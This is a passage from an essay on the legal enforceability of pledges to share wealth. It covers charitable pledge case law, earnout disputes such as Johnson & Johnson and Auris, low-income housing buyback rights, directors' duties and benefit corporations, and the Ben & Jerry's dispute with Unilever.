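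Massachusetts's highest court was stricter. During a long illness, a man told his rabbi four or five times, in front of witnesses, that he would give the synagogue $25,000. The synagogue put the money in its budget and planned to turn a storage room into a library named after him. He died in 1985 without a will. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (Liacos, 1989), the court refused to make the estate pay. It found no evidence that the library plan had led him to make the promise, as Johnston's wish for a memorial had led her to make hers, and it reasoned that budgeting for the gift only recorded a hope of receiving it. The court contrasted the synagogue with a charity that had hired staff and borrowed from banks on the strength of its pledges.

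That distinction puts cautious charities at a disadvantage, because a charity that waits for the money before spending it can show a court little reliance on the pledge if the donor refuses to pay.

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that courts may adopt or ignore, avoids the problem. Under its section 90(2), a charitable pledge is binding "without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance". Iowa's highest court adopted the rule while it was still a draft. Northwestern Bell, a telephone company, had promised $15,000 over three years to a new college in Charles City, Iowa, which soon failed. The college's chairman, John Salsbury, had personally guaranteed a debt to one of its suppliers and ended up holding the pledges that secured the debt.

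In *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Company*, Justice Harris (1974) wrote that if a pledge is unequivocal, "the pledgor should be made to keep his word." He ruled for Salsbury, over two dissents, although Salsbury had not seen the company's letter until shortly before the trial and so could hardly have relied on its wording.

Other donors to the same college did not have to pay, because the Iowa court had already refused to enforce the standard pledge cards they had signed. The professional fundraiser had told several people that the cards were not legal obligations. Northwestern Bell's local manager apparently had no card to hand, so he wrote a letter, which contained no such disclaimer. A disclaimer therefore works even in the state most willing to enforce pledges. The Giving Pledge describes itself as a moral commitment, so it would almost certainly be unenforceable there too.

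By Abely's count, only Iowa and New Jersey have adopted section 90(2) without qualification. She partly blames the Restatement's own commentary. A court must still find that refusing to enforce the pledge would be unjust, and the commentary treats reliance as one sign of injustice. In the synagogue's case, the Massachusetts court saw no injustice in letting the estate keep the money, even assuming that section 90 applied. Abely would rewrite the rule so that the pledge alone is enough.

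English law is less favorable to charities, but it lets donors make a pledge binding by deed. In *Re Hudson*, an 1885 case, a man promised £20,000 to a church fund in installments and died after paying £12,000. The court held that his estate did not owe the remaining £8,000 because the fund had given him nothing in return. English courts generally accept promissory estoppel only as a defense, so a charity can't use it to claim a gift. A promise made by deed, however, is binding even if the charity gives nothing in return. The document must make clear that it is meant to be a deed, and the donor must sign it before a witness and deliver it. For a British member of Founders Pledge, whether the one-page document she signs is a deed may matter more than whether it is called a contract. In the US, a wax seal once made a promise binding in the same way, but most states have abolished or weakened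 its effect.

Uncertain law can also stop people who want to pay. An executor who pays a pledge that the estate did not legally owe may have to repay the heirs with her own money. Harris quoted a legal treatise that blamed a "flood of needless litigation" on executors who would not pay a pledge without a court order. A billionaire who wants her estate to honor her pledge should therefore put the gift in her will, because the executor would then have a clear duty to pay it.

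### Who can sue, and who does

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim to court. If a donor has made an enforceable pledge to a named charity, that charity can sue, but other charities and the people it would have helped can't.

Donors have little power to enforce the terms of a gift once they have paid. The University of Bridgeport closed its nursing school after a foundation had given it money for nursing scholarships. In 1997 Connecticut's highest court ruled that the foundation could not sue, because it had not reserved a right to enforce the terms of its gift. Some states now let a person who sets up a charitable trust sue to enforce it, and donors can write such a right into a gift agreement.

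The state attorney general represents the public's interest in charitable assets and can sue a charity's directors for misusing its money. In principle, the attorney general could also object if directors gave up a valuable claim for no good reason. But the office has many other duties, and directors can usually defend a decision not to sue.

It is not obvious who could enforce a promise to humanity. Courts sometimes let people outside a contract enforce it if it was made for their benefit, but they rarely extend that right to the whole public. A charitable trust can benefit people who can't be individually identified, and the attorney general can enforce it, but a trust needs property. A company that promises to share future profits has set nothing aside, so there may be no trust to enforce. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's charitable purpose, by contrast, relied on money he had already donated.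 A contract such as the Windfall Clause needs to give a particular body the right to collect, or its remedies will be of little use.

Charities seldom sue donors, even when they have a good claim. In 2016 Duke University filed a claim against the estate of Aubrey McClendon, an energy executive, for the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge. It withdrew the claim within about a week. Suing a dead donor's family looks bad and may deter other potential donors from signing pledges. If the donor is alive, a lawsuit also ends any chance of another gift from them, and perhaps from their friends.

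None of the three leading cases involved a working charity suing a living donor. Allegheny College and the synagogue sued estates. Salsbury was a private individual who had lost money when his college failed, and he sued a company.

A charity might not enforce a pledge even when it has a strong claim, as with Buffett's pledge to the Gates Foundation. Buffett had promised in writing. The foundation could have argued consideration, because it had to spend each year's gift in full, and reliance, because it presumably planned its grants around the money. Abely also quotes a 2019 decision from Nebraska, Buffett's home state, in which the court called a charitable subscription a contract, not a gift.

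Buffett could have argued that the spending requirement was only a condition on a gift. Cardozo acknowledged that this is sometimes the case, and suggested asking whether meeting the condition benefits the promisor. Buffett gained nothing for himself from the foundation's faster spending, though he clearly wanted it. The foundation might well have won, but a public fight with its most famous supporter would have been embarrassing.

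### Whether buyers pay earnouts

Because charities are reluctant to sue, it is hard to tell from their experience whether binding promises are kept. Earnouts, the extra price a buyer owes if a company it has bought hits agreed targets, offer a better test. The promise is conditional and is part of a contract negotiated by lawyers for both sides. The sellers want their money and don't need the buyer's goodwill, so they have less reason than charities to avoid suing.

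The best recent figures come from SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026). SRS Acquiom represents the selling shareholders after a deal closes, so it sees what they receive.

| Sales of private companies | How often sellers received anything | Share of the maximum money paid |
|---|---|---|
| Outside life sciences (100 deals, 2021 to mid-2024) | 59% of deals | 21% so far |
| Life sciences (nearly 350 deals since 2008) | 22% of targets due | 19% |

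Outside life sciences, sellers who received anything typically got about half the maximum. The median was 43 cents on the dollar when the buyer had paid $50 million or less up front, compared with 67 cents in larger deals.

Buyers paid 21 percent of the most they could ever have owed, which is not the same as the share of their actual debts that they paid. If a drug fails its trial, the buyer owes nothing for that target and has broken no promise. Some of the unpaid money may also not be due yet. The figures don't show how many buyers refused to pay money they owed, or how many made sure they never owed it.

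Disputes are common. Kip Wallen of SRS Acquiom told S&P Global (2025) that sellers rarely earn the full amount, and that it is "very, very common" for the two sides to negotiate again after the sale. Yet sellers keep accepting earnouts. Outside life sciences, 24 percent of deals had one in 2025, up from a historical norm of about 15 percent (Jenkins, *Earnouts*, 2026). Buyers and sellers often can't agree on what a company is worth, and an earnout lets them postpone the argument. Sellers may think they will collect, or may have no better offer.

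The main difficulty is that the buyer runs the company after the sale, and so can affect whether it hits the targets. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash. It promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots met ten targets by 2024, and agreed to put as much effort into meeting them as it usually put into its own priority devices. The robots met none of the targets in time, and Johnson & Johnson paid none of the extra money.

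*Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and Crough, 2026) reports that within weeks of buying Auris, Johnson & Johnson made Auris's iPlatform robot compete with its own rival project, Verb, planning to keep only one. iPlatform won, but the company then merged the two and used iPlatform partly as a source of parts for Verb. It dropped the plan to seek approval for simple operations first and harder ones later. It also removed staff bonuses tied to some of the targets.

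In September 2024 a Delaware judge awarded Auris's former shareholders more than $1 billion. She found that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise by treating iPlatform worse than a comparable robot of its own. She also found fraud, because the company's chief executive had persuaded Auris to accept a $100 million conditional payment by presenting the target as nearly certain to be met, without disclosing that a patient had recently died in a related study.

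The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this on January 12, 2026, but reversed the judge on iPlatform's first target. The contract tied payment for that target to a specific type of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance, usually the quickest available. The FDA later required a different route meant for novel devices. The trial judge had treated approval by the new route as equivalent, under the rule that parties to a contract must deal with each other in good faith. The Supreme Court said that rule could fill only a gap left by an event nobody could have anticipated, and that the sellers should have originally bargained for the alternative. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, by Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, attributes about $300 million of the original award to that target.

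The final judgment, entered two weeks later, was about $811 million. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders, calls it the largest earnout award in Delaware's history. It equals about 35 percent of the maximum earnout and came almost seven years after the merger agreement. Without a contract, the shareholders would have had at most the fraud claim. But few charities could have paid for a trial and an appeal against Johnson & Johnson.

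Precise wording protects the recipient of a pledge from arguments about what happened, but the Delaware ruling on the first target shows that the wording has to cover every form the triggering event could take. Suppose a company promises to give away shares "on its initial public offering" and then lists its existing shares directly, without offering new ones. A court that follows the ruling might well decide that the company owes nothing, because everyone knew that companies can list that way.

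Vague wording can be just as harmful. Johnson & Johnson's contract let it consider ten factors in deciding how hard to work. The company argued that these gave it wide freedom, but the court ruled that it could use them only within its duty to treat the robots as a priority. Otherwise, the company could have neglected the targets whenever it saw more profit elsewhere. The shareholders won that point because they could measure the company against how it treated its own products. A pledge that lets directors consider "business conditions" gives a court much less to judge them by.

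### The right to buy after fifteen years

Investors in American low-income housing promised to let charities buy buildings cheaply, which is even closer to a promise to share wealth. Keeping that promise became expensive when property values rose.

Under the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, a federal program created in 1986, the owner of a building can claim tax credits for ten years if it keeps rents affordable for at least fifteen. Charities pay too little tax to use the credits, so they form partnerships with investors who can. The investor usually takes nearly all of the formal ownership, and the charity runs the building. In return, many charities receive a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the building after year 15 if the partnership proposes to sell. Someone with such a right must ordinarily match an outsider's offer, but Congress let charities pay as little as the building's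 outstanding debt plus the taxes due because of the sale.

Investors profit from the tax credits alone. In the Sixth Circuit's *SunAmerica Housing Fund 1050 v. Pathway of Pontiac, Inc.* (2022), the investor had put in about $8.7 million and was entitled to nearly all of $11.6 million in credits. But by year 15, investors have used their credits, and a building may be worth far more than expected.

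Tenants' Development Corporation, a Boston charity founded in 1968, ran 185 homes in the South End, where property had become very valuable. The fifteen-year period ended in December 2018. The firm managing the investors' stake told the partnership to find a buyer, then tried to withdraw the instruction, at first claiming it hadn't known about the charity's right. In February 2020 an outside buyer offered $51 million. The partnership calculated the charity's price at $17.1 million, and the charity accepted the next day. The investor then filed a notice in the land records that it had not consented to any sale. The state housing agency withheld final approval, and the charity sued.

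The trial judge ruled partly for the charity and partly for the investor, as WBUR's *South End housing group wins court victory, but may owe investor millions* (2023) reported. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed with him in *Tenants' Development Corporation v. Amtax Holdings 227, LLC* (2025). The investor could not use its right of consent to block a sale to the charity, because that would have made the charity's right to buy worthless. However, the purchase price had to include the taxes the investors would owe when they left the partnership, which the partnership's accountants had put at about $5.4 million.

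That raised the price to roughly $22.5 million, still less than half of the outside offer. But the charity had waited almost five years, and it said its financing and development costs had risen during that time. The court awarded it nothing for the delay because it had tried to buy at the wrong price.

The National Housing Trust's *NHT Notches Important Win* celebrated the ruling without mentioning that the charity had lost on taxes. The Trust had told the court that adding the investors' taxes could, in some cases, push the price above a building's market value. That did not happen in Boston, but in a poorer area the added taxes might make a charity's right to buy useless.

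Courts elsewhere have ruled both for and against charities. The Habitat Group's *Court Affirms Nonprofit's Ownership of LIHTC Site* (2021) reports that an appeal court upheld a charity's ownership of its building, and that lawsuits over these rights have become more common as property values have risen. WBUR's *Courts are handing setbacks to Nixon Peabody clients* (2022) reports that the Brooklyn charity RiseBoro had lost the first round of its fight over a 34-unit building and was then negotiating a settlement.

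Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often investors keep the promise, because nobody sues when the handover goes smoothly. According to LeadingAge's *Threats to Nonprofits in Housing Tax Credit Program*, which summarizes a report by Washington State's housing finance commission, the vast majority of projects reach year 15 as planned and only a small number of charities have had to fight for the building. This is encouraging, since investors made the promise years earlier and keeping it can cost them millions. But the investors had received tax credits in return, unlike someone who promises a pure gift, and in many places the building may not have been worth fighting over.

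The summary attributes much of the trouble to "aggregators", firms that systematically challenge the charities' rights. Bloomberg Law's *Housing Nonprofits Push Congress to Ease Investor Tax Credit Fights* reports that some of the investors now demanding more money bought their stakes from the original funders. An investor who expects to do another deal with the same charities has a reason to stay on good terms with them, but a newcomer who bought in for the profit may not. When a promise takes fifteen years to fall due, the people responsible for keeping it can be people who never made it. A contract still binds them, even though they have no stake in the original investor's reputation.

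Charities have also learned to write better contracts. The National Housing Trust says at least 32 state and local agencies have strengthened their rules using its recommended wording. Those rules will help more with new buildings than with old ones, whose owners signed their agreements decades ago.

### Four forms, from weakest to strongest

| Form | Who can enforce it | What can still go wrong |
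|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Usually nobody | The promisor changes it or stops mentioning it |
| Signed pledge | A named charity, in some places | The wording disclaims legal force, the court finds no reliance, or the charity won't sue |
| Contract with a named recipient | The recipient | The parties dispute the trigger, or the recipient agrees to take less |
| Assets already transferred irrevocably | Nobody needs to enforce payment | The assets lose value, or the donor still influences how the recipient uses them |

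Whether a pledge can be enforced depends more on its legal form than on what it is called. A signed Giving Pledge letter still counts as a public statement, because it names no recipient who could sue and the organization disclaims any legal force. In Iowa, an unequivocal written pledge to a named college is nearly as enforceable as a contract, but in England it may be little more enforceable than a press release unless the donor makes it by deed.

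A contract protects a pledge only if the recipient is willing to enforce it. The two parties can usually agree to change the contract, so it gives outsiders very little protection when the promisor controls the recipient. An independent charity is a better recipient, but one that depends on the promisor for future gifts may behave as Duke did. The Auris shareholders, by contrast, pursued their claim for years because they wanted the money and expected nothing else from Johnson & Johnson.

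Transferring the assets in advance removes the temptation to default, because the donor has nothing left to withhold. But the money may still sit for years in the donor's own foundation or a donor-advised fund, and a bankruptcy court may undo some gifts, as happened after FTX collapsed.

Buffett called his 2006 pledge to the Gates Foundation irrevocable from the beginning, but it became irrevocable only as he delivered the shares. When he stopped giving in 2026, he could not take back what he had given, but he could still give the remaining shares to someone else.

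## Directors' duties and the record of benefit corporations

A company can sign a binding promise only if its directors approve it. American directors can easily give away modest sums but would have more trouble giving away enormous ones, so some critics of profit-sharing pledges are partly right to think that fiduciary duty (the directors' duty of loyalty and care) prevents them from approving one. For a charity waiting for its money, it matters more that the law almost never obliges directors to give anything.

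### How much a company may give away

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, gives every corporation the power to donate "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". A stockholder can still challenge a particular donation as improper, but she usually has to overcome the business judgment rule. Courts applying this rule presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and they don't consider whether the decision was wise.

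To overcome the presumption, the stockholder has to show that the directors had a personal interest in the decision, didn't inform themselves, or acted in bad faith. She can also try to prove waste, which is very hard because she has to show that the company gave something up for so little that no sensible businessperson would have agreed. If most of the directors had a personal interest, the directors normally have to prove that the transaction was fair.

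In 1951 the A.P. Smith Manufacturing Company, which made valves and fire hydrants in New Jersey, voted to give $1,500 to Princeton University. Some stockholders objected that the company's charter didn't allow gifts. The company's president testified that he considered the gift a sound investment, because the public expected companies to support universities and companies needed the graduates. In *A.P. Smith v. Barlow* (1953), the classic case on corporate giving, New Jersey's highest court upheld the gift. The judges noted that it was modest and that the directors had not used it to favor a pet charity.

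In *Theodora Holding v. Henderson*, a 1969 Delaware case, the donor had much more personal influence over the gift. Girard Henderson controlled a company, Alexander Dawson, and had it give stock worth about $528,000 to a foundation he also controlled, for a camp for disadvantaged boys. A company owned by his former wife sued. The judge held that a corporate gift must be reasonable in size, and that the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts was a helpful guide. That limit was then 5 percent of taxable income (it is now 10 percent), and the gift fell within it. The judge also calculated that, after tax savings, each dollar given had cost the stockholders only about 15 cents.

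Directors have escaped liability for far larger gifts. In 1989 Occidental Petroleum agreed to build and fund a Los Angeles museum for the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer, at a cost of at least $85 million. Stockholders sued, and some of them agreed to a settlement that let the museum go ahead. Delaware's Supreme Court approved the settlement in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), partly because a committee of outside directors had reviewed the gift and the stockholders would probably have lost at trial. The trial judge clearly disliked the project and wrote that he might have voted against it if he had been on the committee.

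*Kahn* is weaker support for generous directors than the dollar amount suggests. The court ruled on whether a settlement was acceptable, without a full trial on whether the gift was proper. Each of the three cases also concerned a single project, whereas a company that shares its profits may have to give away a large fraction of them every year.

### When directors put stockholders second

Directors get into more trouble for their reasons for being generous than for the generosity itself. By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of about $112 million, and Henry Ford stopped the special dividends that had paid its stockholders tens of millions since 1911. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industry as widely as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued.

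In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), Michigan's highest court ordered Ford Motor Company to pay a dividend of about $19 million, holding that a business is run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". But it also let the company build a huge new factory, reasoning that judges are not business experts. The company might well have kept more of the money if Henry Ford had argued that cheaper cars and better-paid workers would make it richer.

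The founders of the classified-ads site craigslist feared that eBay, which owned 28 percent of the company, would one day turn the site into an ordinary profit-seeking business. They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute the shares of anyone who bought too many, and defended it as a way to protect the site's culture of public service. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck the plan down. He held that directors who choose a for-profit corporation can't defend such a plan by openly rejecting the aim of making the company valuable to its stockholders.

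But eBay had not asked the court to make craigslist charge for its free ads. A judge would very likely have refused, since directors can always call free ads a way to attract users. Variant's strict reading of the law, that an ordinary company's directors can't put a mission ahead of returns, is therefore more accurate about what directors may admit to than about what they can do.

The rules are tighter if the company is for sale. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's directors had favored one bidder partly because it promised to protect the company's noteholders. Delaware's Supreme Court held that once directors decide to sell control, they must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. A board selling an ordinary corporation for cash therefore can't accept $90 billion from a bidder who will share the profits with the public if another bidder offers $100 billion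 without that commitment. If the company has already signed a contract to share its profits, every bidder has to take the contract into account and will presumably offer less.

### A $20 billion bill

Suppose a start-up's directors promise 20 percent of its yearly profits to a global health charity. They think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the company will ever earn $100 billion in a year, so the possibility of such a year adds $2 million to the promise's expected cost (0.0001 × 0.2 × $100 billion). Fifteen years later the company earns $100 billion, and the charity asks for $20 billion.

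If the promise was only a public statement, the directors have to decide again, and stockholders can sue to stop them from paying. The stockholders could argue that the company already has the goodwill it wanted and would get nothing more for its $20 billion. They could also argue that the gift is twice what the company can deduct from its taxes, which under *Theodora* suggests that it is unreasonable. They would add that any director who sits on the charity's board was not independent, and they would quote the chief executive if she has said that the world's poor need the money more than investors do.

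The directors could reasonably answer that if the company broke such a famous promise, it would lose staff and customers and invite a tax that costs more than $20 billion. A court might accept this from a company earning $100 billion if independent directors had studied the question carefully. But the board couldn't count on winning, and a $2 billion gift would be much safer.

The directors could also refuse to pay. Stockholders are unlikely to sue them for keeping the money, and without a contract the charity might have only a weak claim based on reliance. The directors could then excuse themselves by saying that their duty to stockholders forbids the payment, even if a court would have allowed it.

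A prior contract changes the answer a great deal, because the company now owes the charity $20 billion and paying a debt is not a gift. If stockholders challenge the original decision, O'Keefe's argument applies, and a court would normally look at the expected cost at signing, which was $2 million. People who bought their shares after the signing usually can't sue over it, and Delaware courts generally expect such claims to be filed within three years.

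Stockholders would do better to challenge the contract itself. They might argue that the charity gave nothing in return, or that the old directors had no right to bind their successors so tightly. Delaware courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts that stop directors from doing their duty, mostly in takeover disputes. But companies also limit future directors when they sign long leases or borrow for thirty years.

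Even under a valid contract, directors have some reason to pay less than the company promised. They still owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, so if they think the charity would take $5 billion today to avoid ten years in court, they may offer $5 billion instead of the full amount. The contract is therefore worth most to a charity that can afford to refuse such an offer and go to court.

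### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 for companies that want to pursue a mission openly. Such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in the certificate of incorporation that creates it. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by what the company does, and the public benefit it has named.

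Henry Ford and the directors with the $20 billion bill could have defended themselves much more easily under this law. But the law doesn't require a company to give away 20 percent of its profits, or any other share. Directors meet the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board that considered the charity's request and gave $50 million would probably satisfy that test. A board that gave nothing and spent the money on research that served the company's stated benefit might satisfy it too.

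The people a benefit corporation is supposed to help can't enforce its directors' balancing duty, because only stockholders can sue over it. Directors also owe those people no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed, at least $2 million worth of shares if that is less.

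In a private company worth $100 billion, a 2 percent stake is worth $2 billion. Listing the company would cut the stake needed to sue a thousandfold, to $2 million, which a small foundation or a few committed employees could afford. But most stockholders gain nothing personally by making the company more generous. Even a stockholder who won would more likely get a court order requiring the directors to weigh the public's interests properly than an order to pay a particular charity.

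The reporting duty is also light. The Delaware Code's *Periodic statements and third-party certification* (2023) requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The directors choose the objectives they report on. The company must publish the statement or use an outside standard only if its own certificate or bylaws require it.

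Delaware law originally required the holders of two thirds of a company's shares to approve dropping benefit corporation status, and at first required 90 percent to approve adopting it. Stockholders who objected to such a change could also have a court value their shares and be paid that value in cash. In 2020 the legislature removed these special voting requirements and the right to be paid in cash. Now the directors and the holders of a simple majority of the voting shares can usually adopt or drop the status, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires a larger vote.

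The 2020 amendments also protected directors. Owning stock in the company no longer counts by itself as a conflict of interest when directors balance stockholders' interests with the public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. If a director with no conflict fails to balance these interests properly, the law doesn't treat her as having acted in bad faith or disloyally unless the certificate provides otherwise. In most companies, this means she won't have to pay damages. Supporters wanted to encourage more companies to adopt the status, and more did. But a founder who controls the board and most of the votes can now drop it at any time.

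### How few companies report

Most other states that offer a similar legal status require more than Delaware does, usually a yearly public report that measures the company's performance against an outside standard. In 2015, J. Haskell Murray, a business law professor, found that fewer than one in ten of the companies he checked had published one. Maxime Verheyden's larger review in 2018 also found poor compliance.

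This result is discouraging, because writing a short report is about the easiest promise a company can keep. But it doesn't show that the companies neglected their missions. Many were tiny, some had probably stopped doing business, and their owners may not have known that the law required a report. They also risked little by not reporting, since most states have no one assigned to check. Minnesota is stricter, and companies there must file a report with the state every year or lose their status as benefit corporations.

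Nobody can repeat Murray's count for Delaware, where the largest benefit corporations are, because the state doesn't require them to publish anything. The figures are also old. A recent count that separated working companies from dormant ones would be more useful than another total.

### Etsy, xAI and the companies that stayed

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, is the usual example of a company that gave up its mission, though it was never legally a benefit corporation. In 2012 it earned B Corp certification, a private label from the nonprofit B Lab, and it kept the label when it went public in 2015. But B Lab required certified companies in Etsy's position to legally become benefit corporations too, and gave Etsy until the end of 2017 to do so.

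Before that deadline, the share price fell and investors demanded higher profits. In May 2017 the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and that year the company cut about a fifth of its staff. In November the new chief executive, Josh Silverman, announced that Etsy would not convert and would let its certification lapse. He said converting was complicated and untested for a listed company.

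He had a point, because under the law at the time Etsy would have needed approval from two thirds of its shares and might have had to buy out objectors. But investors who had just forced out a chief executive were also unlikely to want directors with a wider duty. In 2021, after Delaware had relaxed its rules, the listed software company Veeva converted with almost all the votes cast in favor, probably in part because its investors were happy with its profits.

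xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dropped the legal status itself. It had incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, and had given up the status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own public mission. CNBC found the change in state records and reported it in August 2025, more than a year after it happened. Like the climate targets that companies stopped mentioning, the commitment disappeared without an announcement, and for a long time hardly anyone noticed.

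Other companies have kept their benefit corporation status through a stock market listing, including the insurer Lemonade and the egg producer Vital Farms in 2020 and the glasses maker Warby Parker in 2021. These listings show that investors will buy shares in such companies, but not that the status makes a company share its profits. Shortly before its listing, Lemonade gave 500,000 new shares to a foundation it had set up. That gift committed real money to charity, but an ordinary corporation could have made it too.

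OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025, and Anthropic was one from the start. Neither company's status determines how much of its profits the public will receive.

### How Ben & Jerry's wrote its mission into a sale

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, already known for its political campaigns and charitable giving, tried to protect its mission by contract instead. Its directors got unusual terms when Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $326 million. Co-founder Ben Cohen has often said that the law forced the directors to sell to the highest bidder. The law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz disagree, pointing out that the company had strong defenses against a takeover and that Vermont, where it was incorporated, let directors consider more than the price.

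The merger agreement, which Cohen later filed in court (*Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, 2022), set up a board of eleven, on which Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, could choose only one member besides the chief executive. Seven independent directors would choose their own successors, and Conopco promised not to remove any of them unless a majority of the seven asked it to. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of the brand, and could block new products and marketing that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and had final approval of the annual business plan.

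The agreement also committed Ben & Jerry's to giving at least $1.1 million a year to charity for at least ten years, rising with inflation and sales. After that, the gifts would continue unless the activities and performance of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, stopped being "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". The foundation could also lose its share if a trustee disparaged the company or its products.

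Unilever's chief lawyer in the United States, Ronald Soiefer, said the deal was distinguished by its permanence: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." For a long time he was right. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, according to its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). That is about $2.8 million a year, and much of it came after the ten-year minimum had ended. The independent directors also kept a Vermont factory open and resisted cheaper ingredients. This record of a company keeping a promise to share money compares well with most of the pledges in earlier sections.

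The dispute began in 2021, when the Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Ben & Jerry's noted in its *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022) that Unilever publicly recognized the board's right to make such decisions. But investors and Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel, sued Unilever over the decision. In 2022 Unilever sold Zinger the rights to the brand there.

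The board voted 5 to 2 to sue, with both Unilever appointees voting no, and asked a judge to block the sale. Unilever replied that the deal had "already closed", Fortune (2022) reported. The judge refused to block it, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever promised again to respect the board's authority and agreed to pay $5 million to organizations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Under a later amendment, it also agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

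### What the directors could enforce

The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and later a post mentioning Donald Trump. They also said Unilever pushed out Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. By their account, the head of Unilever's ice cream business had told Stever to fix his board and warned, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Unilever denies censoring anyone and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

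In 2025 Unilever held back most of the money for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation while it audited the charity. The auditors found conflicts of interest and weak governance and financial controls, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026). The foundation disputes the findings.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum that December. Within days, the plaintiffs say, Magnum demanded limits on how long the foundation's trustees could serve and on what they could say about Magnum. It also imposed a nine-year term limit and a new code of conduct on the independent directors, and used these rules to remove Mittal immediately and two other directors by the end of the year. Magnum maintains that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum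 Ice Cream Company*. It has also accused Mittal of abusive and unprofessional conduct, and she is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

On August 21, 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, without deciding whether Unilever had betrayed the social mission. He wrote that the directors' powers "are limited and outlined exhaustively", and suing for the company was not among them (Inklebarger 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*).

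The directors had argued that this reading made the promise meaningless. Ben & Jerry's was a party to the merger agreement, but its independent board was not. If only Unilever, or a chief executive it had appointed, could sue in Ben & Jerry's name, then Unilever could break the agreement and no one independent of it could sue. This is a strong argument about what the founders must have wanted. But the agreement also named the outsiders who could enforce particular clauses, and it named none for most of the clauses in dispute.

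| Promise | Who could enforce it, besides the companies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Not to remove independent directors without their colleagues' consent | Any director in office just before the breach | The challenge to the new eligibility rules can go ahead |
| To leave the board in charge of the social mission and brand | Nobody | Castel dismissed most of these claims |
| To give at least $1.1 million a year to charity | Nobody | More than $68 million reached the foundation before the dispute |
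| To give the foundation $5 million at the time of the sale | The foundation | Not in dispute |
| To make the payments in the 2022 settlement | The directors, who had signed it | The claims over missed payments can go ahead |

Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported that the directors can sue for the settlement money on their own behalf, and that Unilever and Magnum agreed those claims could proceed for now. The case therefore continues, with Magnum replacing Unilever as the main defendant. The independent board has so far done best where a document gave its members, by name or by office, a right of their own. Its "primary responsibility" alone let it stop the owner only while the owner was willing to comply.

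Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen argues that the company appointed the directors improperly. A spokesperson told Wells-Spackman that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement requires (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

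The foundation, which also had to leave its offices in July, plans to suspend its work on December 31, 2026 unless a court rules in its favor. Magnum says it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*) and calls the foundation's account a "mischaracterization". Both statements could be sincere, since Magnum may be willing to fund a charity whose trustees accept its conditions.

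Cost can't explain much of this. Ben & Jerry's has more than $1 billion in revenue and grew by 9 percent in the first nine months of 2026 (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). The foundation's average of $2.8 million a year is less than 0.3 percent of that revenue. This promise broke down in a fight over who controlled the company's public statements and its charity, whereas Mowshowitz expects companies to break promises that become expensive.

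Better drafting might have saved the yearly gifts. The agreement let the foundation sue for the one-time $5 million, and the same sentence could have let it sue for the yearly gifts too. The foundation would still have had to convince a judge that Unilever was unreasonable to find the foundation's work unacceptable.

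## Caps on profit and how they were lifted

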